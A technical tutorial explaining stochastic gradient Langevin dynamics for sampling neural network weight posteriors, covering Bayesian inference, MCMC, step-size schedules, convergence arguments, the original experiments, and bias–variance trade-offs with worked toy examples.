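# Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics for sampling neural network posteriors and estimating uncertainty

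## Why sample a neural network's weights at all?

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws many plausible settings of a neural network's weights, whereas ordinary training produces only one. Welling and Teh (2011) proposed it in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* for datasets too large for the sampling methods available at the time. SGLD takes the small gradient steps of ordinary training and adds random noise to each one, so the weights keep moving among settings that fit the data. A user saves copies of the weights along the way, runs a new input through every copy, and uses the spread of the outputs to judge how far to trust the prediction.

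### Training by minibatch gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. Training usually starts from random weights and reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit N labelled examples. The loss typically has the form

L(θ) = r(θ) + ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ),

where ℓᵢ is the misfit on example i and r is a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points uphill, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

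An exact gradient takes a pass through all N examples. Minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids this by drawing n examples at random and multiplying their summed gradient by N/n, so that it stands in for the whole:

θ ← θ − (ε/2) [ ∇r(θ) + (N/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ) ], with the sum running over the minibatch.

Here ε is the step size, and the factor of one half is a convention in the sampling literature. The estimated gradient is correct on average but noisy. The noise is worth accepting because, with N = 50,000 and n = 100, SGD makes 500 updates with the computation needed for one full gradient.

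If the step size ε stayed fixed, the noise would keep the weights jittering forever, so the classical recipe shrinks ε during training. The step sizes must add up to infinity so that the weights can reach a good region from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the jitter dies away. Welling and Teh explain that the weights then converge to a single peak of probability. A different random start may lead to a different solution with an equally low loss, but one training run returns only one θ and no information about the alternatives.

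Sampling the weights matters most for unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one, and users often take a probability near one to mean the prediction is reliable. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a two-class example in which this is a mistake. A single fitted function, extended well beyond the training points, assigns a distant input to class 1 with probability 1. Passing the whole range of functions that fit the data through the same softmax gives a probability that reflects how little the data determine at that distance.

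### From one setting to a distribution

Bayesian statistics supplies the range of functions by giving every setting of the weights a probability. It starts from a prior, p(θ), which describes the weights before any data arrive. For neural networks the usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, concede that no theoretical argument makes this choice better than another and that its appeal is mathematical convenience. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

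p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator in Bayes' rule averages the likelihood over every setting of the weights the prior allows. Nobody can compute that integral for a network with millions of weights, which is the main reason the field needs approximations.

The numerator, by contrast, can be computed from the usual training loss. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux* that a classifier's cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood, and that a weight decay term ‖θ‖²/(2γ²) is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with variance γ². If L(θ) is the sum of these two terms, exp(−L(θ)) is proportional to the posterior, and ordinary training finds one of the posterior's peaks, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The cross-entropy must be summed over all N examples, but most training code minimises the mean, and leaving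 out the factor N gives a far broader distribution than the posterior.

To predict the label y of a new input x, the Bayesian recipe averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution, and with S sampled settings θ₁, …, θ_S it becomes a plain average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, θₛ).

Averaging over S samples requires S passes through the network for each prediction and storage for S copies of the weights. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue strongly for sampling, but estimate that a prediction from recent sampled models takes up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from a single network.

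A toy problem in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) shows the benefit of averaging several networks. It has 20 points scattered around the curve y = x³. Suppose we draw several networks that fit those points and plot each one as a curve. The curves stay close together among the points, because any curve that passed far from them would have a low likelihood. Beyond the last point there are no data to constrain the curves, so one may bend upwards while another flattens out. The average of the curves is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. In this problem, averaging improved the results most in regions far from the training points.

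Functions sampled from the posterior disagree away from the data only if the prior allows functions that match on the data and differ elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simple example where it does not. Their model has only two candidate functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and g generates data on a limited interval. The data rule out h, so the posterior puts all its weight on g, and the uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including far outside the interval. A neural network can represent many more functions, but the example shows that Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee that sampled functions will disagree widely far from the data.

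### Two kinds of uncertainty

The width of the bundle reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right and which more data could reduce. The scatter of the points around the true curve reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Even someone who knew the curve exactly could not predict the next measurement perfectly, and collecting more points would not change that. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of a blurry image that does not contain enough information to identify the object in it. Jospin and colleagues explain the distinction in Bayesian terms, with the likelihood encoding aleatoric uncertainty and the posterior encoding epistemic uncertainty.

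Averaging the predictions of sampled networks can hide whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input or from too little training data. If ten sampled networks all give even odds that a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7, the stroke is probably ambiguous, and more training data would not help. If five networks instead assign near-certainty to a 1 and the other five to a 7, the average is still fifty-fifty, but more examples of similar digits could resolve the conflicting predictions. A single network cannot reveal such a conflict, and this is the main practical reason for sampling.

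A posterior over weights does not cover everything a modeller might be wrong about. If the architecture cannot represent the true relation between inputs and labels, all the sampled networks may agree on a wrong prediction.

### Drawing weights with a Markov chain

Nobody can draw independent samples directly from a network's posterior, so samplers approach it with a Markov chain, a sequence of random states in which each state depends only on the one before it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods construct the chain so that, in the long run, it spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

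The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm is the classical way to construct a Markov chain that samples from the posterior. From the current weights θ, it proposes a nearby candidate θ′, for instance by adding Gaussian noise, and computes the ratio of p(D | θ′) p(θ′) to p(D | θ) p(θ). The intractable p(D) cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. If the ratio is 1 or more, the chain moves to θ′. If it is smaller, say 0.3, the chain moves with that probability and otherwise stays at θ for that step. Small proposals are often accepted but move the chain only a short distance, while large ones are mostly rejected.

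The early states reflect the starting point more than the posterior, so users discard them as burn-in. Users must judge how many to discard. The tutorial *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023) discards 25% of the chain for a simple one-parameter model and suggests that neural networks will probably need 50%. This can mean many steps, and *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure of 150,000 steps as a quick burn-in.

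Mixing is how quickly the chain's position stops depending on where it started and covers the whole distribution. It is slow when the posterior has several modes, meaning separate regions of high probability, with improbable ground between them. Even inside one mode, successive states resemble each other, so 1,000 saved states carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well:

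effective sample size = S / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)),

where ρₖ is the correlation between states k steps apart. If the correlation starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a tenth with each further step, the bracketed sum is 9, and 1,000 states are worth about 53 independent ones.

A chain may cover a network's predictions well even if it covers the weights badly, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the output. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore computes the effective sample size from network outputs on a grid of inputs. In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) show, on classification problems with small networks, that a chain that has not converged in weight space can still give highly accurate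 predictions. Good accuracy therefore does not prove that a chain has sampled the posterior.

These methods were impractical for large datasets because each step required too much computation. The acceptance ratio contains the likelihood of all N examples, so the algorithm must process the entire dataset for every proposed move, including those it rejects. Samplers that use gradients to find better proposals must compute those over the full dataset as well. Welling and Teh wrote in 2011 that every MCMC method they knew of had this requirement. SGLD uses minibatch gradients and skips the acceptance test, which introduces some error in the distribution it samples.

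According to Sommer and Rügamer, sampling once took 10 or 100 times as long as training, but with current methods it takes about as long as the initial training run, provided that each chain starts from a good solution. Most applications so far involve models with millions of parameters, and most practitioners still cannot sample all the weights of a model with billions.

### The methods SGLD competes with

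Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference method, but it needs a lot of compute. It treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over the loss surface with momentum. It follows the particle for many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point, which yields long moves with few rejections. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC with full-data gradients on 512 of Google's TPU chips. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They recommended HMC for studying the posterior and checking methods that need less compute, not for everyday use.

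Deep ensembles are the simplest alternative to sampling. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks from different random starts, five by default, and average their predictions. Each network is the end point of an ordinary training run, so the ensemble can reach several modes but does not explore the region around any of them. Sommer and Rügamer consider deep ensembles a strong baseline, but a valid approximation of the posterior only in special cases.

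Monte Carlo dropout needs just one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time, pass the same input through the network repeatedly, and use the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimisation. It starts with a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and variances until the result is as close to the posterior as the family allows. Storing a mean and a variance for each weight doubles the number of parameters. Early versions such as Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), did not scale well to larger networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), Shen, Daheim and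 colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 773 million parameters this way, using nearly the same amount of computation as the standard optimiser Adam.

The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on a network's trained weights. The curvature of the loss sets its width, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat. The number of entries in the full curvature matrix is the square of the number of weights, which is too many to store for a large network. The software that Daxberger and colleagues released therefore by default applies the method only to the last layer and keeps all other weights fixed.

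## How does added noise turn gradient steps into posterior samples?

SGLD's central idea comes from Paul Langevin's description of a particle in a fluid, pushed by a steady force and by random collisions with the surrounding molecules. The particle never comes to rest, but if the collisions have the right strength relative to the force, the share of time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. To sample a posterior, we treat the network's weights as the particle's position and choose the force so that this distribution is the posterior. The result is exact for motion in continuous time with full-data gradients. SGLD takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from a minibatch, so we need a further argument to show that it samples the posterior.

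### The Langevin diffusion

Write π(θ) for the posterior p(θ | D). The Langevin diffusion is the equation

dθ = ½ ∇log π(θ) dt + dB.

The first term, the drift, moves the weights toward higher log posterior probability. The second is Brownian motion, which over a short time dt adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance dt to each weight. The noise keeps the weights from settling at a peak, as they would in ordinary training, and the drift keeps them from wandering off without limit.

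The intractable p(D) drops out here too, because it does not depend on θ and the gradient of its logarithm is zero.

To see why π is the right distribution, imagine a large crowd of particles that all follow this equation independently, with density p(θ) at some moment. In one dimension, count how many cross a given point. The drift carries them across at a rate equal to density times velocity, which is ½p∇log π. For the kicks, suppose that in time dt each particle jumps a distance √dt to the left or right with equal chance. Half of those just left of the point cross to the right, and half of those just right of it cross to the left. If the crowd is denser on the left, more particles cross rightwards, and the net flow per unit of time works out at −½∇p. The total flow is

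J = ½ p ∇log π − ½ ∇p.

When the crowd has density π, the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π reduces the drift term to ½∇π, which cancels the diffusion term. The net flow is then zero everywhere, so the density doesn't change and π is a stationary distribution.

Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*, check the balance between drift and noise on a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², for which the drift is −θ/(2σ²). Suppose a large set of samples starts with variance σ². Over a time dt, the drift multiplies each sample by 1 − dt/(2σ²), which lowers the variance by dt − dt²/(4σ²). The noise adds dt back. As dt shrinks, the leftover dt²/(4σ²) becomes negligible and the variance stays at σ².

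The noise variance must be exactly dt. If it were T·dt, the same cancellation would instead hold for a density proportional to π^(1/T), which is flatter than the posterior π when T is above 1 and sharper when T is below 1.

Zero net flow at π is not enough to make the distribution of particles converge to π from a different starting distribution. *Langevin without a potential* (Peyré, 2026) also requires that the density have a finite total area and that the particles not escape to infinity in finite time. With a smooth drift and noise in every direction, π is then the only stationary distribution, and the particles' distribution approaches it from any starting point. A density proportional to 1/√(1+θ²) fails because its tails fall so slowly that its area is infinite. These conditions don't guarantee fast convergence, which can take a very long time if π has several modes.

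### Finite steps and the Metropolis correction

A computer cannot follow the diffusion continuously. The simplest remedy, the Euler–Maruyama method, holds the gradient fixed for a short time ε and then recomputes it:

θ′ = θ + (ε/2) ∇log π(θ) + η, with η drawn from N(0, ε).

Repeating this step gives the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. Its long-run distribution differs a little from π because each step uses a fixed gradient, even though the true gradient changes during the step.

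The formula can fail completely when the posterior is steep enough. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Teh, Thiery and Vollmer, 2014) gives the example of the density proportional to exp(−θ⁴). The diffusion behaves well because the drift always points back towards zero. The discrete step moves θ to θ − 2εθ³ plus noise. With ε = 0.01, a chain that starts at 11 overshoots zero by more at each step, jumping to about −15.6, then to 61, then to −4,400.

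The Metropolis correction removes the error. It treats θ′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

min{ 1, [π(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [π(θ) q(θ′ | θ)] },

where q(θ′ | θ) is the Gaussian density for proposing θ′ from θ. The random-walk proposals described earlier were equally likely in both directions, so q cancelled. Langevin proposals lean uphill, and the ratio of the two q terms compensates for this. A chain that already has distribution π then moves from θ to θ′ as often as from θ′ to θ, for every pair of points, so π is exactly stationary at any step size. In the example above, the jump from 11 to −15.6 would practically never pass. The smaller the step, the smaller the error that needs correcting, and the rejection rate falls towards zero.

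The correction uses the likelihood of all N examples. Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019), in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, explain that dropping it saves little computation if the gradient also uses all the data, because computing that gradient often takes at least as much computation as the correction. The corrected algorithm can also take larger steps, since the correction can reject bad ones. Dropping the correction is therefore worthwhile only if the gradient also takes less computation.

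### The SGLD update

Welling and Teh made both changes at once. They estimated the gradient from a minibatch, as in ordinary training, and left out the test:

θ ← θ + (εₜ/2) [ ∇log p(θ) + (N/n) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ] + η, with η drawn from N(0, εₜ).

The sum again runs over the minibatch, and the step size εₜ may change from one step t to the next. In pseudocode:

```
choose starting weights θ and step sizes ε₁, ε₂, …
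for t = 1, 2, 3, …
    draw n of the N examples at random
    g ← ∇log p(θ) + (N/n) × sum of ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) over the minibatch
    η ← a new Gaussian draw for each weight, mean 0, variance εₜ
    θ ← θ + (εₜ/2) g + η
    after burn-in, save θ together with εₜ
```

Without the lines for η, this is minibatch SGD on the loss L from the previous section, whose gradient is −∇log π. Generating the noise takes very little compute, so an SGLD step takes about as long as an SGD training step.

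Adapting ordinary training code requires converting the learning rate. Most code multiplies the gradient of the mean loss L/N by a learning rate r, so the corresponding ε is 2r/N. For N = 50,000 and r = 0.1, ε is 4×10⁻⁶, and the injected noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 per weight. Leaving out the factor N would set the noise variance to 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45 at every step, which is enough to wipe out most trained weights.

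### A toy model

Suppose we estimate the mean θ of N = 10,000 measurements with variance 1, using a flat prior. The posterior is a Gaussian centred on the sample average x̄ with variance 1/N = 10⁻⁴, so its standard deviation is 0.01. The full gradient of the log posterior is N(x̄ − θ).

A minibatch of n = 100, drawn with replacement, has an average that misses x̄ by a random amount with variance 1/100. The gradient estimate multiplies that error by N, so the gradient noise has variance

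V = N²/n = 10⁸/100 = 10⁶.

The update multiplies the gradient by ε/2, so gradient noise contributes a variance of (ε/2)²V to each step. Injected noise contributes ε.

| Step size ε | Variance from gradient noise | Variance from injected noise | Ratio | Pull towards x̄ per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 5% of the distance |
| 4×10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2% |
| 4×10⁻⁷ | 4×10⁻⁸ | 4×10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.2% |
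| 10⁻⁷ | 2.5×10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 | 0.05% |

At ε = 10⁻⁵ most of the randomness comes from the choice of minibatch, and that randomness is not calibrated to the posterior. At ε = 10⁻⁷ the injected noise is 40 times as large as the gradient noise, and the chain behaves almost as if it used full gradients. But the chain also moves more slowly at this step size. As the last column shows, it takes about 2,000 steps, or 20 passes through the data, to lose most of its dependence on the starting point, compared with about 20 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵.

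In a single step at ε = 10⁻⁷, the noise is much larger than the drift. Suppose the chain is at x̄ + 0.02, two standard deviations out. The drift moves it back by 0.00001, while the injected noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. But the drift always points toward x̄, whereas the noise from different steps partly cancels. After 1,000 steps, the average distance the chain has drifted back and the standard deviation of the accumulated noise are both about 0.008.

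### Why the gradient noise fades

The table contains the core of Welling and Teh's argument. The variance from gradient noise is proportional to ε², while the variance from injected noise is proportional to ε, so their ratio, εV/4, goes to zero as the steps get smaller. The error from using finite steps also goes to zero, as does the probability that a Metropolis test would reject the move. Late in the run, an SGLD step is therefore nearly a full-data Langevin step that would almost certainly pass the test.

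The chain's rule changes at every step, so convergence needs a further argument. That argument groups the steps into blocks whose step sizes add up to a small constant ε₀. Suppose a block has K steps of size ε₀/K. The injected noise has a total variance of ε₀, whatever K is. If the gradient noise has variance V at each step, its total contribution is K·(ε₀/2K)²·V = ε₀²V/(4K), which vanishes as K grows. The weights hardly move within a block, so the drifts add up to roughly (ε₀/2)∇log π. The block therefore acts like one Langevin step of size ε₀ with the full gradient.

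In the toy model, one step of size 10⁻⁵ adds gradient noise with variance 2.5×10⁻⁵ and injected noise with variance 10⁻⁵. Splitting it into 100 steps of size 10⁻⁷ reduces the total gradient-noise variance to 2.5×10⁻⁷, while the total injected variance stays at 10⁻⁵. The 100 minibatches of 100 examples add up to 10,000 examples, so averaging out the gradient noise takes as much data as computing one full gradient.

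Welling and Teh call this reasoning an "intuitive argument", and several of its steps are heuristic. A block imitates a Langevin step of fixed size ε₀, and without a Metropolis test, the long-run distribution of such steps is only close to the posterior. Welling and Teh also infer that the whole sequence of states converges because a subsequence does, which is not valid in general. They do not bound the small errors that build up over an unlimited number of steps, and they list "a solid proof of convergence" as future work.

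Teh and colleagues supplied a convergence proof three years later. They showed that averages over the chain converge to posterior averages, and that the chain's path converges to the Langevin diffusion as the steps shrink. Their main conditions are that the drift points back towards the centre when the chain is far away and that the gradient does not grow too fast with distance, which rules out densities like exp(−θ⁴). They also warn that their analysis typically does not apply to high-dimensional or multimodal posteriors. A neural network's posterior is both, so the proof does not settle whether the method converges for neural networks.

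The 2011 argument compares variances, which can also miss rare but very large gradient noise. In *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, Paulin and Whalley (2026) construct noise that is almost always zero but has occasional huge spikes. In one example, spikes of ±20,000 occur once in 100 million steps on average, yet the variance is only 4. For posteriors with a single, well-curved peak and a fixed step size, they prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the step size if the fourth moment of the noise is bounded. If only the variance is bounded, they can guarantee only that the error shrinks with the square root of the step size, and the spiky noise shows that no better guarantee is possible. A dataset in which a few examples have enormous gradients would produce this kind of noise, which would be hard to detect from the measured variance.

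### Shrinking the steps

Welling and Teh kept the two classical conditions on SGD step sizes, that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The schedule εₜ = a(b + t)^(−γ) meets both when 0.5 < γ ≤ 1.

In SGLD, the step sizes add up to the elapsed time of the diffusion, so the condition that their sum is infinite gives the chain unlimited time to move. It also makes the total variance of the injected noise infinite. The total variance from gradient noise stays finite because it is proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes, which the other condition keeps finite.

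The squared step sizes don't need a finite sum. Teh and colleagues require only that the step sizes decrease to zero and have an infinite sum. They find that the best rate of decrease is t^(−1/3), for which the sum of squares is infinite. In a simulation with a Gaussian mean, much like the toy model but with 100 data points and minibatches of 10, they tried exponents from 0.1 to 0.5. The error fell fastest at about 0.33.

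Even with the best schedule, in which steps shrink as t^(−1/3), cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many steps, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo sampling needs only 100 times as many samples. If steps shrink as t^(−γ) with γ = 0.55, the value Welling and Teh used, the same theory gives about 28,000 times as many steps. Teh and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the shrinking steps, not the minibatches.

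Shrinking steps also affect how to average the samples. A thousand steps of 10⁻⁵ cover as much time on the diffusion's clock as 100,000 steps of 10⁻⁷. A plain average would give the second stretch 100 times the weight of the first, although its states lie so close together that they carry no more information. Welling and Teh therefore weight each state by its step size:

average of f ≈ (ε₁f(θ₁) + ε₂f(θ₂) + …) / (ε₁ + ε₂ + …).

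For a prediction, f(θ) is the network's output with weights θ. If the step size is constant, the formula reduces to the plain average over samples.

### When sampling begins, and what it costs

Early in a run, when the steps are large, gradient noise dominates and the algorithm moves toward a good region as SGD would. Later, when the steps are smaller, the injected noise dominates and the algorithm samples from the posterior. The change happens automatically, which Welling and Teh considered perhaps the biggest advantage of the method. But samples from the first phase do not represent the posterior, so it helps to know when the second phase has begun.

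Their test is the sampling threshold. It takes the ratio from the toy model, εV/4, in the direction of weight space where gradient noise is strongest:

α = (ε/4) · λmax(V) = (εN²/4n) · λmax(Vₛ).

With many weights, V is a covariance matrix and λmax is its largest eigenvalue, the variance in the noisiest direction. Vₛ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, which the user can estimate from the current minibatch. Sampling has begun once α is far below 1. The "Ratio" column gives α for the toy model, where it reaches 0.1 only when ε falls to 4×10⁻⁷. Nemeth and Fearnhead state the same rule in terms of the minibatch, which should be large enough for the injected noise to dominate. The toy model would need minibatches of 2,500 to reach α = 0.1 at ε = 10⁻⁵.

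The threshold also gives an estimate of how many steps sampling takes. For large datasets, the posterior's covariance is roughly the inverse of N·Vₛ, so the step size at the threshold is about 4αn/N times the posterior variance in its narrowest direction. A random walk with steps of variance ε takes about σ²/ε steps to spread over a distance σ, so crossing the posterior in that direction takes about N/(4αn) steps, or 250 in the toy model at α = 0.1. Each step uses 100 examples, so this takes two and a half passes through the data. Crossing a wider direction takes longer, in proportion to its variance, unless the user rescales the steps by direction (preconditioning).

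Crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/n steps, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the size of each minibatch, so the algorithm has to process the whole dataset. Welling and Teh therefore concluded that the method is "not a silver bullet". By this estimate, minibatches reduce the computation per step but not per independent sample.

More recent theoretical results are more favourable to minibatches. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues, 2026) compares how much computation SGLD and full-gradient Langevin steps need to estimate a posterior average to a given accuracy. Full gradients need less only if the number of data points is smaller than one divided by the permitted error, and then only when SGLD uses small minibatches. For 10,000 data points, that means a permitted error below 0.0001, which is 1% of the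 toy posterior's standard deviation. In most other cases SGLD needs less computation, and for large datasets the reduction can approach a factor of N/n. These results leave out constant factors and assume that every data point pulls the parameters towards a single centre, so they don't apply directly to neural networks.

Another way to deal with the remaining error is to bring back the Metropolis test but use it rarely. *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients* (2021) describes a sampler that takes many minibatch steps and then applies one test with the exact likelihood, whereas Welling and Teh had hoped for a test that needs only minibatches. The sampler needs a different update rule because the acceptance probability is always zero for some popular stochastic gradient samplers.

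### The first experiments

Welling and Teh tested SGLD on three models, none of them a neural network. The smallest had two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. Each of the 100 data points was equally likely to come from a Gaussian centred on θ₁ or one centred on θ₁ + θ₂. The posterior has two modes, one near the true values (0, 1) and another near (1, −1). Welling and Teh ran SGLD with minibatches of a single point for 10,000 passes, or a million steps, while ε fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples closely matched the true posterior when plotted, including the second mode. They also recorded the variances and found that, as predicted, gradient noise was larger at first and injected noise was larger later. In a second run, they computed how often a Metropolis test would have rejected the move, and this rate fell to zero as the step size decreased from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸.

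This is good evidence for the mechanism, in a problem where the modes lie close together and a million steps are affordable.

The second model was logistic regression, a linear classifier, on a dataset called a9a with 32,561 examples and 123 features. With minibatches of 10, test accuracy levelled off in less than one pass through the data, and the joint probability of the data and parameters levelled off within ten passes. The results are averages over 50 runs with different splits into training and test data. SGLD learned quickly, but SGD would have too. Welling and Teh did not compare the spread of the samples with the true posterior, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well SGLD estimates uncertainty.

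The third model, independent component analysis (ICA), recovers separate source signals from recordings that mix them, using a matrix of parameters that undoes the mixing. Here Welling and Teh did compare SGLD with a reference, the Langevin algorithm with full gradients and a Metropolis test. On 1,000 artificial data points from six channels, α fell to 0.1 after about 10,000 of 500,000 iterations. Three of the six sources were Gaussian, and ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another, so the data did not determine part of the matrix. SGLD moved among several modes in that part, while the reference sampler explored two, and less thoroughly. The two samplers' uncertainty estimates for those components were very different and also changed from run to run.

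SGLD and the reference sampler agreed much better on real data, which consisted of 17,730 time points from ten magnetic sensors that recorded brain activity. Their posterior plots and their uncertainty for each component looked very similar. SGLD produced 500,000 samples in 800 seconds, while the reference sampler took 9,000 seconds to produce 100,000.

Those times make SGLD look about 56 times as fast per sample, but its samples were much closer together. The paper takes the effective sample size to be proportional to the sum of the step sizes. SGLD's step sizes followed (0.1/N)·t^(−0.55), which adds up to about 81/N over the run. The reference sampler used a constant step of 1/N, for a total of 100,000/N minus the steps the test rejected. Unless the test rejected nearly every step, the reference sampler simulated far more diffusion time per second of computing. The similar plots show that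 SGLD described this posterior well, but the experiment does not show that it did so more efficiently.

Step sizes that shrink to zero have since become less common in practice. Welling and Teh suggested holding the step size constant once the rejection rate would be negligible, and Nemeth and Fearnhead report that users often fix it from the start. The chain then keeps moving at a steady pace, but it no longer converges to the exact posterior. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) explains that both the finite steps and the gradient noise bias the chain's long-run distribution.

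## What does the choice of step size cost?

With a fixed step size, SGLD settles into a distribution that is wider than the posterior. Smaller steps bring this distribution closer to the posterior, but the chain then needs more steps to explore it. For a Gaussian posterior, we can calculate both effects exactly.

### How much too wide?

Take a posterior over one weight with mean μ and precision A, meaning that its variance is 1/A. The gradient of its log density is −A(θ − μ). Writing x for θ − μ turns the SGLD update into

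x′ = (1 − εA/2) x + (ε/2) ζ + η,

where ζ is the gradient noise, with variance V, and η is the injected noise, with variance ε. The three terms are independent, so their variances add up. Once the chain has settled down, x and x′ have the same variance s, which must satisfy

s = (1 − εA/2)² s + ε²V/4 + ε.

Solving for s gives the stationary variance:

s = (1 + εV/4) / (A(1 − εA/4)).

The correct value is 1/A. The numerator contains the error from gradient noise, where εV/4 is the ratio of gradient noise to injected noise. The denominator contains the error from finite steps, which would remain even with full-data gradients. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015) derives the same formula in different notation. It also shows that the chain's mean is correct in this model at any step size for which the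 chain is stable, which requires ε to be below 4/A. Above that limit, each step overshoots the mean by more than the last.

Each step removes a fraction εA/2 of the distance x, so the chain takes about 2/(εA) steps to forget where it was. In the toy model of 10,000 measurements with minibatches of 100, A is 10,000 and V is 10⁶:

| Step size ε | Chain's variance relative to the posterior's | Steps to forget its position | Passes through the data |
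|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.03 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 | 200 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 | 20 | 0.2 |

Gradient noise causes nearly all of the excess variance. With full gradients, even the largest of these step sizes would give a variance only 1.03 times the correct one.

In every row, the excess due to gradient noise (0.025, 0.25 or 2.5) multiplied by the number of passes equals one half. The minibatch size n does not affect this product, because a larger minibatch has less gradient noise and allows a larger step, but each step processes proportionally more data. For the variance to be right to within 1%, the chain needs 50 passes to decorrelate from its current position, whether n is 10 or 1,000.

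Full-data Langevin dynamics gives the same product, because its excess variance is about εA/4 and it takes 2/(εA) steps, each a full pass through the data. Minibatches therefore save no computation in this model for a given relative error in the posterior's variance, which agrees with Welling and Teh's rough estimate.

Vollmer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for growing datasets. When the estimate of the posterior variance must be accurate in relative terms, computation grows as the same power of the dataset size N with minibatches as with full gradients. SGLD reduces the computation from almost N² to almost N when only the absolute error in the second moment of θ has to vanish. This absolute target is easier to meet because the posterior narrows as data accumulate.

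The same distinction matters for the more favourable results of Majka and colleagues, who fix an absolute error. In one of their experiments, with 100,000 data points and a permitted error of 0.001, SGLD needed about 700,000 single-example gradients and the full-data method needed 90 million. But their settings imply a posterior standard deviation of about 0.0004, which is smaller than the permitted error, so a chain could meet the target with a badly wrong spread. With 100 data points, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.012, so the same permitted error is small relative to the spread. In that case, SGLD with minibatches of 20 needed about four times as many gradients as the full-data method.

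Majka and colleagues also dispute an earlier claim that minibatch size doesn't affect the total computation SGLD needs. In their formulas, it does once minibatches are large enough for the finite-step error to exceed the error from gradient noise. Below that point, it makes little difference. With 100,000 data points, the computation needed was almost the same for minibatches of 20, 50 and 100.

### Gradient descent as an approximate sampler

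If gradient noise widens the distribution, it can also do some of the work of the injected noise. For plain SGD, the stationary variance is

s = (εV/4) / (A(1 − εA/4)).

At ε = 4×10⁻⁶ in the toy model, εV/4 equals 1. SGD then has 1.01 times the posterior variance, and SGLD has 2.02 times. At this step size the minibatches already supply the right amount of noise, so adding more makes the sampler worse. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) develops this idea by deriving the constant step size that brings SGD's stationary distribution as close as possible to the posterior.

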